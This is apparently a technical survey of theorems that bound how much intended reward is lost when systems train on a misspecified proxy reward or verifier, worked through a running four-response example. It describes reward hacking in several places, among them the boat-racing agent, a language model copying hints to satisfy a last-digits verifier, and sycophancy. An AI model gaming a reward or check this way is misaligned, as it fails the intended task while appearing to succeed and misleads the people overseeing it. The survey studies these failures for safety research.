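# Performance guarantees for learned systems trained on a misspecified reward or objective

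## The specified reward, the intended reward and what a guarantee says

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a program or a person scores the action with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models. A language model's action is a written response to a prompt. The system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

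The specified reward, usually called the "proxy reward" in papers, is the one the system trains on, whether an engineer wrote it by hand or fitted it to data. The intended reward, or "true reward", would express what the designers want, but in most applications nobody can write it out. The two can differ greatly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a boat-racing game in which the trained agent circled a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, earning a high score while losing every race. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the specified reward rises while the intended reward falls.

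*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the handful of sources that supply the specified reward for language models. Developers may collect people's choices between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to them, or have another language model judge the responses. For mathematics and programming they often use a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. A reward model reduces judgements that depended on context to a single score, an AI judge introduces its own biases, and a verifier that checks only the final answer ignores how the model reached it.

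A performance guarantee is a theorem that limits how badly a trained policy can do. The guarantees in this report limit the loss of *intended* reward, even though training has access only to the specified reward. This is impossible without further assumptions.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in only four ways, and the specified and intended rewards both range from 0 to 1. The reference policy is a trusted starting point, such as the model before reinforcement learning.

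| Response | Reference probability | Intended reward | Specified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The specified reward equals the intended reward on A, B and C but is wrong on D, the worst response, which the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries.

The specified reward is excellent by the usual statistics. Under the reference policy, it has a correlation of about 0.97 with the intended reward and a mean squared error of 0.001 × 1² = 0.001. A designer who draws 100 responses from the reference policy and scores each one by hand has a 90 per cent chance of not seeing D, in which case the two rewards agree on every response in the sample. Yet unrestrained training on the specified reward moves all the probability to D, because D has the highest specified reward. Specified reward rises from about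 0.50 to 1, and intended reward falls from about 0.50 to 0. A policy that always answered C would have earned an intended reward of 0.8.

The example is only slightly contrived. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model with the same structure, with one good output and many rare bad ones that an automatic judge overrates. In their experiments on drafting clinical notes and on sycophancy, reward hacking persisted after they corrected the judge with labels on typical outputs of the starting model.

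### Return, occupancy and regret

In a task with many steps, a policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. Its return under a reward R is the discounted average reward it collects:

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the factor (1 − γ) rescales the sum so that it is a weighted average of the rewards at single steps. The occupancy measure of the policy records where that weight falls:

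μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

In plain terms, μ(s, a) is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, combine the two definitions into J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a). Write R for the intended reward and R̂ for the specified one, and it follows that

J(π, R̂) − J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · [R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)].

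So the gap between the two returns is the error in the reward, weighted by how often the policy encounters it. The same reward can therefore be accurate for one policy and useless for another. With a single prompt and a single response, the occupancy measure is the list of response probabilities, so the error on D gets weight 0.001 under the reference policy and weight 1 under a policy that always answers D. In longer tasks, the occupancy measure contains more information than the action probabilities, because a slight change of action at each step can lead to quite different states.

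The regret of a policy π under a reward R is its shortfall in return against a comparison policy π′, J(π′, R) − J(π, R). Always answering D has a regret of 0.8 against always answering C and about 0.50 against the reference policy. A regret figure means little without the comparison policy and reward used to compute it.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Many guarantees depend on how far training has carried the policy from the reference policy, π₀. For a single prompt the common measures are:

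- KL divergence: KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a)/π₀(a)], the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities.
- Coverage coefficient: C(π) = Σ π(a) · [π(a)/π₀(a)], the average of the ratio itself.
- Chi-squared divergence: χ²(π‖π₀) = C(π) − 1.

Both averages run over responses drawn from the new policy π. A coverage coefficient of 1 means the new policy is the same as the reference policy. For a policy that always gives the same response, the coefficient is one over that response's reference probability, or roughly how many samples from the reference policy it takes to see the response once. Laidlaw and colleagues define chi-squared this way, using occupancy measures for tasks with many steps. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) includes an extra factor of one half in its definition, so its coverage coefficient equals one plus twice the divergence.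 Constants taken from one paper therefore need adjusting before they are used with the other's definition.

| Policy | KL | Coverage | χ² | Specified reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| D raised to 5%, the rest scaled down | 0.15 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Always C | 2.31 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always D | 6.91 | 1,000 | 999 | 1 | 0 |

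The row with D at 5 per cent is already a case of reward hacking. Its KL divergence is about a sixteenth of that for always answering C, while its chi-squared divergence is about a quarter. KL is the more lenient measure because it takes the logarithm of the ratio, and a response that has become fifty times as likely contributes only ln 50, or 3.9, per unit of probability. KL never exceeds χ², but χ² can be enormous while KL stays modest. The difference matters in practice because the standard way to train a language model on a reward model is to maximise

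J(π, R̂) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where the weight β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues argue that this penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. Chi-squared is no cure-all either. In the table it too puts the slightly hacked policy closer to the reference than the best policy, so a ceiling on distance low enough to exclude the former excludes the latter as well.

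### What ordinary regret bounds leave out

Reinforcement learning theory has had strong regret bounds for years, but they are guarantees about the specified reward, which may differ from the intended one. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) proves such a bound for a learner that plays K episodes of H steps, T = KH steps in all, in an environment with S states, A actions and unknown transition probabilities. Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the learner played, summed over the episodes. Once T is large enough, regret grows no faster than √(HSAT), up to constants and logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that order. The average shortfall per step therefore tends to zero as T grows.

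But the values in that sum all come from the reward the learner receives, which Azar and colleagues take as known. The proof uses no other reward.

For the four responses, H = 1, S = 1 and A = 4. If the constant in the bound is one, total regret in specified reward after 10,000 prompts is at most √40,000 = 200. Every answer other than D adds at least 0.2 to this regret, so the learner must have answered D at least 9,000 times. Its regret in intended reward, relative to always answering C, is then at least 7,200 and still growing in proportion to the number of prompts. A learner with a better regret bound settles on D, the wrong answer, sooner. The algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. This bonus helps it find D, so D's rarity under the reference policy offers no protection.

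Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, find the same gap in the training of language models with verifiers. They treat training as gradient flow, an idealisation in which the policy follows the gradient of the specified reward in infinitely small steps. The verifier's acceptance rate then changes at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which cannot be negative, so the acceptance rate never falls. This guarantee "applies only to the overall acceptance probability", and the share of accepted answers that are wrong may rise or fall.

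They also ran the experiment, in which a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint satisfied the verifier but failed the task. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent of all its answers were correct. They designed the hints to produce this failure, so the figures don't estimate how often it happens elsewhere. The results do show that a model can succeed almost perfectly on the specified reward while failing almost completely on the intended one.

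### The three parts of a guarantee on intended reward

A theorem about intended reward has to bound the weighted sum of reward errors for the trained policy. This requires an assumption that links the specified and intended rewards. It also requires either a limit on optimisation that keeps the policy where the link holds, or further information about the states the policy visits.

The simplest assumption linking the two rewards is that they never differ by more than some ε on any response. It gives a guarantee without a limit on optimisation. The trained policy does at least as well as the comparison policy in specified reward, and switching to intended reward changes each policy's score by at most ε, so the regret is at most 2ε. But the assumption is seldom believable. Everitt and colleagues remark that all their examples violate it, including the boat race. In the four-response example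 ε is 1, which gives a regret bound of 2 on a scale that only runs to 1. One could instead assume that the specified reward never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the intended reward. This condition is called "unhackability", and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorems about it.

More often, theorists assume only that the two rewards are close on average over responses from the reference policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure this closeness by mean squared error in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, and Laidlaw and colleagues measure it by correlation. In the running example, the mean squared error is 0.001 and the correlation is 0.97.

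When the reward is learned from human choices, an assumption about how people choose links it to the intended reward. This is usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response a to response b with probability e^R(a) / (e^R(a) + e^R(b)). With the intended rewards above, people would choose C over A about 60 per cent of the time. Huang, Zhan and colleagues adopt this model in their 2024 paper and also assume realisability, meaning that the class of policies under consideration contains the theory's target policy.

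An average over the reference policy is barely affected by responses that the policy almost never gives, so a guarantee covering them needs more than that average. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues explored two approaches: giving the agent richer data than its own reward signal, and using randomness to limit how strongly it optimises. Penalties on KL or chi-squared divergence also limit optimisation, as does stopping training early.

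Richer data has to come from outside the specified reward. Moya and colleagues prove this for verifiers by comparing a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients have the same distribution in both worlds, so no monitor that uses only the training record can distinguish them. Similarly, in the example with four responses, changing the intended reward of D from 0 to 1 leaves every log of the training run unchanged, even though it makes always answering D the best policy instead of the worst.

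Their remedy is auditing, in which somebody finds out whether particular accepted answers are correct and training then pushes against the audited errors. Let q(t) be the share of accepted answers that are wrong at time t. They show that

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + G · (1 − e^(−λκt)) / (4λκ),

where λ is the strength of the correction, κ an assumed minimum for how well it works, and G a cap on the pressure towards errors from the verifier's reward. The initial share of errors dies away and leaves at most G/(4λκ). The proof requires the audits to cover every wrong answer that the policy gives and the verifier accepts. In the digit task the method got by with much less: audits of a quarter of the accepted answers brought correctness to 95.2 per cent, against 97.2 per cent with full auditing. That is encouraging, but the result with partial audits is an observation about one small task and lies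 beyond the trajectory bound.

This theorem gives a failure rate. Others give a regret, as in both papers by Huang and colleagues, or an improvement over the reference policy, as in Laidlaw and colleagues, who give a lower bound on the gain in intended reward. That bound can be negative, in which case it is not evidence of a gain. These kinds of conclusion do not readily convert into one another. In the four-response example, leaving the reference policy unchanged ensures that nothing gets worse, but it yields 0.30 less intended reward than always answering C.

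### Five questions to put to any guarantee

Because the theorems differ in all these respects, comparing them requires a fixed set of questions.

1. What does the guarantee assume about the reward, or about the human who supplies it?
2. Can anyone check that assumption?
3. What does it cost in data, labels or queries?
4. Which quantity does it bound, and against what standard?
5. What falls outside it?

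The theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues is a convenient test case. They begin with a cheap judge, buy expert labels for n outputs, correct the judge, and train on the corrected reward with a KL penalty of weight β. The shortfall is then at most

F · Var(R − R̂) / (2β).

Here R̂ is the corrected reward, and the variance is the variance of its remaining error over the outputs chosen for labelling. F is a coverage factor, the largest ratio that training could produce between an output's probability and its probability of being chosen for labelling.

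F depends on the intended reward, which nobody knows. To get a usable number, the paper assumes that both the expert's reward and the corrected reward lie within a certain distance of the original judge, and it states that this typically cannot be verified. For the four responses, the assumption would have to allow for an error of 1 on D, but a designer who had seen only A, B and C would have no reason to allow for any error.

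The number of expert labels needed depends heavily on which outputs the experts label. In the paper's stylised example, 100 bad outputs together make up 1 per cent of what the starting model produces, and the correction repairs the judge only on labelled outputs. Even with 7,000 labels on the starting model's own outputs, the paper's formulas give a 95 per cent probability that the trained model produces a bad output at least a tenth of the time. If the experts instead label outputs from a distribution built to cover what training might favour, about 1,540 labels remove the problem with the same probability. Much of the theorem's value lies in this comparison, which is more reliable than any single figure for the bound.

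What the theorem bounds is regret, relative to the policy that the same penalised training would have produced from the intended reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to conclusions of this type, because a shortfall from the best achievable result may be harmless or disastrous. They propose two other standards. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is that of a course of events with no relation to human preferences, as if the benefits of past human effort had gone. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

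V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

In Marklund and colleagues' grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 or less is at least halfway to catastrophe. In the four-response example, suppose that leaving the prompt unanswered is worth 0.3. Always answering A then has a regret of 0.4 against always answering C and does worse than the reference policy, but it is still better than not answering. Always answering D does harm. The severity of that harm depends on an orthogonal value, which the example does not include. Calculating one for a realistic setting looks hard. Marklund and colleagues calculate it for the grid world but argue informally for the computer game Minecraft.

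The theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues does not cover training runs that miss the exact optimum of the penalised objective, because its proof assumes that training reaches it. The theorem also treats the experts' labels as the intended reward, so if a physician reliably overlooks a certain kind of error in a clinical note, that error adds nothing to the regret.

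## Why no guarantee holds without assumptions

Changing the intended reward of response D from 0 to 1 does not change the training record. Several impossibility theorems build on this observation. Some prove that a bad specified reward can satisfy a given condition, while others prove the stronger result that every specified reward of some kind, or the average one, will turn out badly. Only the stronger result is a forecast, but the weaker one is enough to rule out a guarantee, because a guarantee has to cover every case its assumptions allow.

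### When the reward may be wrong in any way

Everitt and colleagues assume the least. In their model, each state of the environment has an intended reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The corruption can differ from state to state. In the boat race, the function leaves the reward unchanged on most of the course and inflates it in the lagoon. The agent isn't given the function, but its regret is measured against a policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment and the corruption function. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the environments the agent might be in.

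Their "no free lunch" theorem applies when every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then, for any policy π,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ · (worst-case regret of the worst policy).

So the cleverest learner can at best halve the regret of the most foolish one.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the intended reward of every state is 1 minus the original and the corruption function undoes the reversal. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both, and its two intended returns over t steps add up to t. Its two regrets therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so at least one of them is at least half that gap.

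The intended rewards for responses A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0 in the original, and 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 1 in the mirror image. The agent observes 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in both cases. Always answering C has a regret of 0 in the original and 0.8 in the mirror image, while always answering D has a regret of 0.8 in the original and 0 in the mirror image. Tossing a fair coin between C and D has a regret of 0.4 in both, and no policy has a lower maximum regret across the two cases.

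Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a reward that may be corrupt in any way has no connection with the intended one. It is more troubling that some mild assumptions help so little. They next suppose that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high intended rewards are common. Even if the agent maximises expected *intended* reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence about it, in some classes of environments its worst-case regret per step still tends to 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt.

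With n = 4, suppose the observed rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the agent visits every state before settling in the one whose observed reward is 1. In another environment with the same observed rewards, that state's true reward is 0.25, and the state with an observed reward of 0.25 has a true reward of 1. Corrupting two states is therefore enough to cause a regret of 0.75 per step. This proves that the class contains a bad environment, but not that such an environment is likely, and an agent with an accurate prior could still do well on average.

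Better data can make a guarantee possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so no other observation can reveal that the reward is inflated. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another, perhaps from a supervisor's actions, stories or an occasional careful human evaluation. Suppose the reward observations from at most q states are false, and the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. The agent can then identify the intended reward from the safe observation or by majority vote. It learns the whole reward function in finite expected time, and its average regret tends to zero.

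A finite learning time can still be very long. Their bound is 4D · A^(2D) · S³ steps, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and getting from any state to any other takes at most D steps in expectation. With 100 states, 4 actions and D = 10, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. It applies to an agent that explores at random, and one that plans its search should need far fewer steps.

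A more serious limitation is that the errors must depend on where the agent is when it looks, not on what it is looking at. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty sensor. But if D is an answer that fools every judge, all the reports about D are wrong in the same way, and the majority vote confirms the mistake. Everitt and colleagues suggest different assumptions for supervisors who misjudge systematically.

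### Rewards that never reverse a ranking

Suppose instead that the specified and intended rewards are both fixed, and ask whether an improvement in one can ever be a deterioration in the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the pair hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π, R̂) < J(π′, R̂) and J(π, R) > J(π′, R).

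A pair with no such reversal is unhackable. An unhackable pair is of little use if its rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable pairs if the set of policies contains an open set, which means that it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to that policy's. The set of all policies meets this condition.

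The proof uses the fact that return is linear in the occupancy measure. Each reward defines a direction in which return rises fastest, and small changes to the policy can move the occupancy measure in any direction the environment permits. Unless the two directions are the same, some small step raises return under the specified reward and lowers it under the intended one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same result by comparing the gradients of the two returns at each policy. If no step in an open region raises one return while lowering the other, the gradients agree throughout the region. Returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one region extends to all policies.

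In the running example, moving 0.1 percentage points of probability from A to D raises the specified reward by 0.0006 and lowers the intended reward by 0.0004. Such reversals also occur among policies that are nearly optimal for the specified reward and among policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets and the theorem therefore applies to them. For example, near the policy that always answers D, raising the probability of D from 95 to 96 per cent and lowering that of C by one percentage point raises the specified reward by 0.002 and lowers the intended reward by 0.008.

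Unhackable pairs of rewards are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with an intended reward of 1. It can clean any combination of rooms, so it has eight policies. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom gives an unhackable pair. Rewarding it for only the attic does not, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Rooms can safely be left out of the reward here as long as their combined intended reward is no greater than that of any single room that remains.

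This safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Suppose the specified reward again covers only the attic and bedroom. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 in specified reward but 1.9 in intended reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the general theorem for finite sets of policies. In the corrected version, for any intended reward and any finite set of policies whose occupancy measures do not all lie on one line, there is a non-trivial specified reward that is unhackable with respect to the intended one but not equivalent to it. The original required only that two of the policies have different occupancy measures. That condition is too weak because, when the occupancy measures all lie on one line, every difference in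 return is a multiple of a single number, so a second reward can only keep the whole ranking, reverse it or give all the policies the same return. The occupancy measures of the reference policy and the versions of it with D raised to 5 and 10 per cent lie on such a line.

The proof of the corrected theorem gradually changes the intended reward into its negative along a path that avoids trivial rewards. At some point on the path, a strict preference must become a tie before any preference has reversed, and the reward at that point is the one required. Without the condition about lines, trivial rewards could block the path. For the four policies that each always give a single response, a reward that scores A and B at 0.5, C at 0.8 and D at 0 would meet the requirement. The construction offers little help to a designer who doesn't have the intended reward, because it starts from that reward.

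Hackability is also a very strict standard, because even a tiny reversal counts. If the specified reward of D were 0.01 instead of 1, the pair would still be hackable, even though no policy change that raised the specified reward could lower the intended reward by more than 0.01. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they suggest counting only reversals that are large or likely.

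*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the idea of counting only large reversals for the case where the reward is correct but the agent plans with an inaccurate model of the environment. A reversal counts only if one policy is better by more than ε in the model and the other is better by more than ε in the real environment. If the model's transition probabilities are wrong by at most δ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences), no such reversal occurs as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is below √(ε/δ). The proof adds the two gaps and compares the sum with the largest error in either policy's return. The same argument shows that if every policy's specified return is within ε of its intended return, no two policies can have their ranking reversed by more than ε in both returns.

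### Rewards that leave something out

The existence of a reversal among the policies doesn't imply that training will find it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which it must. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and a resource constraint forces trade-offs between them. People's utility, which corresponds to the intended reward, rises with every attribute. The specified reward also rises with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.

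As long as an attribute omitted from the reward is above its minimum, reducing it slightly frees resources for a rewarded one. So if optimisation converges, it leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum, which might still be tolerable.

Their main theorem adds the condition that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while utility stays at or above u. Under this condition, for every level u and every incomplete reward of this kind, complete optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is both necessary and sufficient.

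The sufficiency proof takes the states whose utility is at least u and picks the one with the highest specified reward. Lowering the omitted attribute slightly and raising a rewarded one increases the specified reward further. The maximum must therefore lie outside the set, so an optimiser that keeps increasing the specified reward must eventually push utility below u. Unlike the theorem on hackability, this result covers *every* specified reward that omits an attribute, so within the model it predicts that such an optimiser will cause this drop in utility.

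Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. Optimisation might first move them to 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises utility to its maximum of 20. It ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility has fallen to 14.1, although the specified reward has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

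The loss in this example is modest because pushing an attribute below zero would free no resources, as its square would start to grow again. Losses can grow arbitrarily large only if the optimiser can keep gaining by reducing an omitted attribute further. Whether it can do so in a given application is an empirical question, and the answer determines whether the theorem applies.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the principal can do better by using a reward that refers to the full state or by updating the reward as the state changes. The main theorem's proof depends on the reward being fixed and incomplete, and each remedy removes one of those features.

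*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a different objection, from the philosopher Sven Neth, that the omitted-attribute result considers too narrow a range of rewards. A simplified reward could respond to every attribute and still weigh them too crudely. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) discusses when maximising a simplified measure is harmful, with examples that include judging education by test scores and health by step counts.

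Cross and colleagues study rewards of this kind, which rise with every attribute that people value but may trade one off against another at the wrong rate. They assume that the attainable combinations of attributes are bounded. A combination is efficient if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. They prove that some reward of this kind drives utility down to η or below, however the optimiser works, if and only if some efficient combination has utility of at most η.

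The reward in the recommendation example can instead include all four attributes, with none allowed to go below zero. The combination 10, 0, 0, 0 is then efficient, because increasing any other attribute would reduce revenue, but its utility is 10, half the maximum. A reward that weights revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the other attributes leads to a nearby combination, with a utility of about 10.3. This is lower than the utility reached by leaving out two attributes and weighting the other two equally. Yet a reward that includes every attribute can never lead to an inefficient combination such as 0, 0, 0, 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is that every incomplete reward is bad, whereas this theorem shows only that some complete rewards are bad, and others are harmless if they have the right weights.

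### When a single wrong state is enough

Another approach drops attributes and requires the specified reward to agree with the intended one almost everywhere. Cross and colleagues begin with a finite set X of states and rewards between 0 and 1. Training ensures that the two rewards disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. An optimiser then moves probability towards the states with the highest specified reward, and as its power goes to infinity, all the probability ends up on those states. Cross and colleagues call a specified reward catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, the expected intended reward falls to its lowest possible value in that limit.

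If the intended reward is not constant and no state has an intended reward of 1, a catastrophic specified reward exists if and only if β ≥ 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. When β < 1/|X|, the two rewards must agree on every state. When β ≥ 1/|X|, we can construct a catastrophic specified reward by giving the worst state a reward of 1 and leaving the rest unchanged.

Their illustration is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. If both trains turn, they crash.

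| Switch settings | Intended reward | Catastrophic specified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn | 0 | 1 |

With four states, a permitted disagreement rate of one quarter does not exclude this reward. Each extra switch doubles the number of states, so at a junction with 20 switches, the permitted rate would have to be below one in a million to exclude such a reward.

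The four responses have the same structure, with D in place of the crash. The specified reward is wrong on one response in four if each counts equally, but on only one in a thousand if responses are weighted by how often the reference policy gives them. Cross and colleagues also prove a version for continuous states in which the designers can choose any sampling density. The designers require the two rewards to agree to within α except with probability below β. However small α and β are, a catastrophic specified reward always exists, because one can add a spike at the worst state and make it narrow enough that its probability stays below β. Sampling that exact state with positive probability can rule out total catastrophe, but the designers would need to know where it is.

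Perfect states make the finite case somewhat easier. If the intended reward takes at least three values, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/|X|, where m is the number of perfect states, because a catastrophic reward must now lower the score of every perfect state as well as raise the score of the worst one. If even one perfect state kept its score of 1, some optimiser could end up there. For example, if the intended and specified rewards of C were both 1, a wrong score on D would only create a tie. That is still hardly a guarantee, because an optimiser could break the tie in favour of D.

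All of these theorems show that a bad reward could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce such a reward. Cross and colleagues say so, and describe the spike in their continuous proof as not particularly natural. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the rewards that training produces, which their model doesn't have.

Some harmful errors are much more natural than a spike. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can pass through an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, before reaching a terminal goal that gives a large reward M. It then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the specified reward is correct except that it gives M/20 at the instrumental goal. An agent that stays there receives M/20 at every step, which is more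 than the average reward per step from making the whole journey and then waiting. An agent that maximises the specified reward therefore never goes on to the terminal goal. The designer's mistake was to reward progress, which many people who write reward functions by hand have probably been tempted to do.

### How much information a safe reward needs

A conclusion about typical rewards requires a definition of "typical". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, provide one by treating the intended reward and the environment as random. Before the agent learns about the environment, the designer sends it information about the intended reward, in code, human choices or any other form. The agent builds its specified reward from that information, then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected specified reward.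 Rewards depend only on outcomes, so their theorem does not cover training that scores actions directly, such as imitation of human behaviour.

They measure the designer's information by the mutual information I(R; R̂), the number of bits that the specified reward reveals about the intended one. A k-bit message can convey at most k bits of this information. Performance below a safety threshold V† counts as catastrophic. The threshold is at most the "contemporary value", the best result available to a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the intended reward. It is at least v, which is half a standard deviation above the mean intended reward from optimising an arbitrary, unrelated reward. The same three researchers proposed a similar definition of catastrophe elsewhere, using baseline and orthogonal values.

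Marklund and colleagues prove that, if expected performance is at least V†, then

I(R; R̂) ≥ (1/p) · d(V†, v),

where d(a, b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The function d is the KL divergence between two biased coins, in bits. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and for small v it is roughly V† · log₂(1/v). The other factor is 1/p, where p is the highest expected attainability of any outcome. An outcome's expected attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over environments. If p is small, any single safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the specified reward has to contain a long list of alternatives.

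A toy version of the proof shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose each outcome is safe with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and has a random label from 1 to 1,000. The environment picks one label at random and makes only the outcomes with that label attainable. The agent then picks the attainable outcome with the highest specified reward. Since the designer doesn't know which label it will be, the specified reward has to rank a safe outcome first under many different labels. A blind choice is safe 1 per cent of the time, and making it safe half the time takes d(0.5, 0.01), or about 2.3 bits, for each label. Each outcome has only one label, so what the designer reveals about the outcomes under one label doesn't help with another. The total is therefore at least 1,000 × 2.3, or 2,300 bits. Because d is convex, the total is no smaller if the specified reward does better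 under some labels than others.

This theorem covers every specified reward that carries too little information, including the best of them. It therefore predicts average performance under the assumed distribution, without relying on an unlucky or contrived choice of reward.

The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. A person's choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so at least 4 million choices would be needed. Collecting that many would be expensive but conceivable. If p were one in a trillion, at least 4 trillion choices would be needed.

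Marklund and colleagues expect the true figure to be prohibitive. They consider a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of future prompts, data and logs. They say that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But the theorem counts only the bits needed to pick out *some* safe record, not a particular one. If one record in a thousand were safe, that would take about 10 bits. It would take a terabyte only if safe records were an extremely small share of the total. They could be, since nearly all terabyte-long strings are noise, but then a short instruction to avoid noise would rule out most of the unsafe records.

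The theorem rules out short instructions like that by assuming that the intended rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about another, however similar. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption in a second theorem, which divides the outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same intended reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the highest expected attainability of any group.

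They argue that this makes little difference in a deterministic environment, because similar outcomes should be attainable together. If every outcome in a group is attainable whenever one is, the group is no easier to reach than its members. But if a group has a million outcomes, and each is independently attainable with a chance of one in a million, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 per cent, and the factor 1/p falls from a million to 1.6. Real environments presumably lie between these extremes. Reward models also generalise from one group to another, which neither theorem allows for. So the bound is a good explanation of how a fixed reward could fail for a very capable agent, but it is weak evidence about how much human feedback any actual system needs.

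### A little optimisation can still help

All the disasters in this model require an agent that optimises to the limit. Marklund and colleagues also prove a result for weaker optimisation, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". The agent starts from an even mixture of the policies that are best without any information. It then maximises expected specified reward with the usual KL penalty for moving away from that mixture, weighted by 1/λ, where λ is the optimisation pressure. If the policies in the mixture sometimes differ in intended reward, then for any limit on the designer's information, however small, some specified reward within that limit and some positive λ give more intended reward than the contemporary value.

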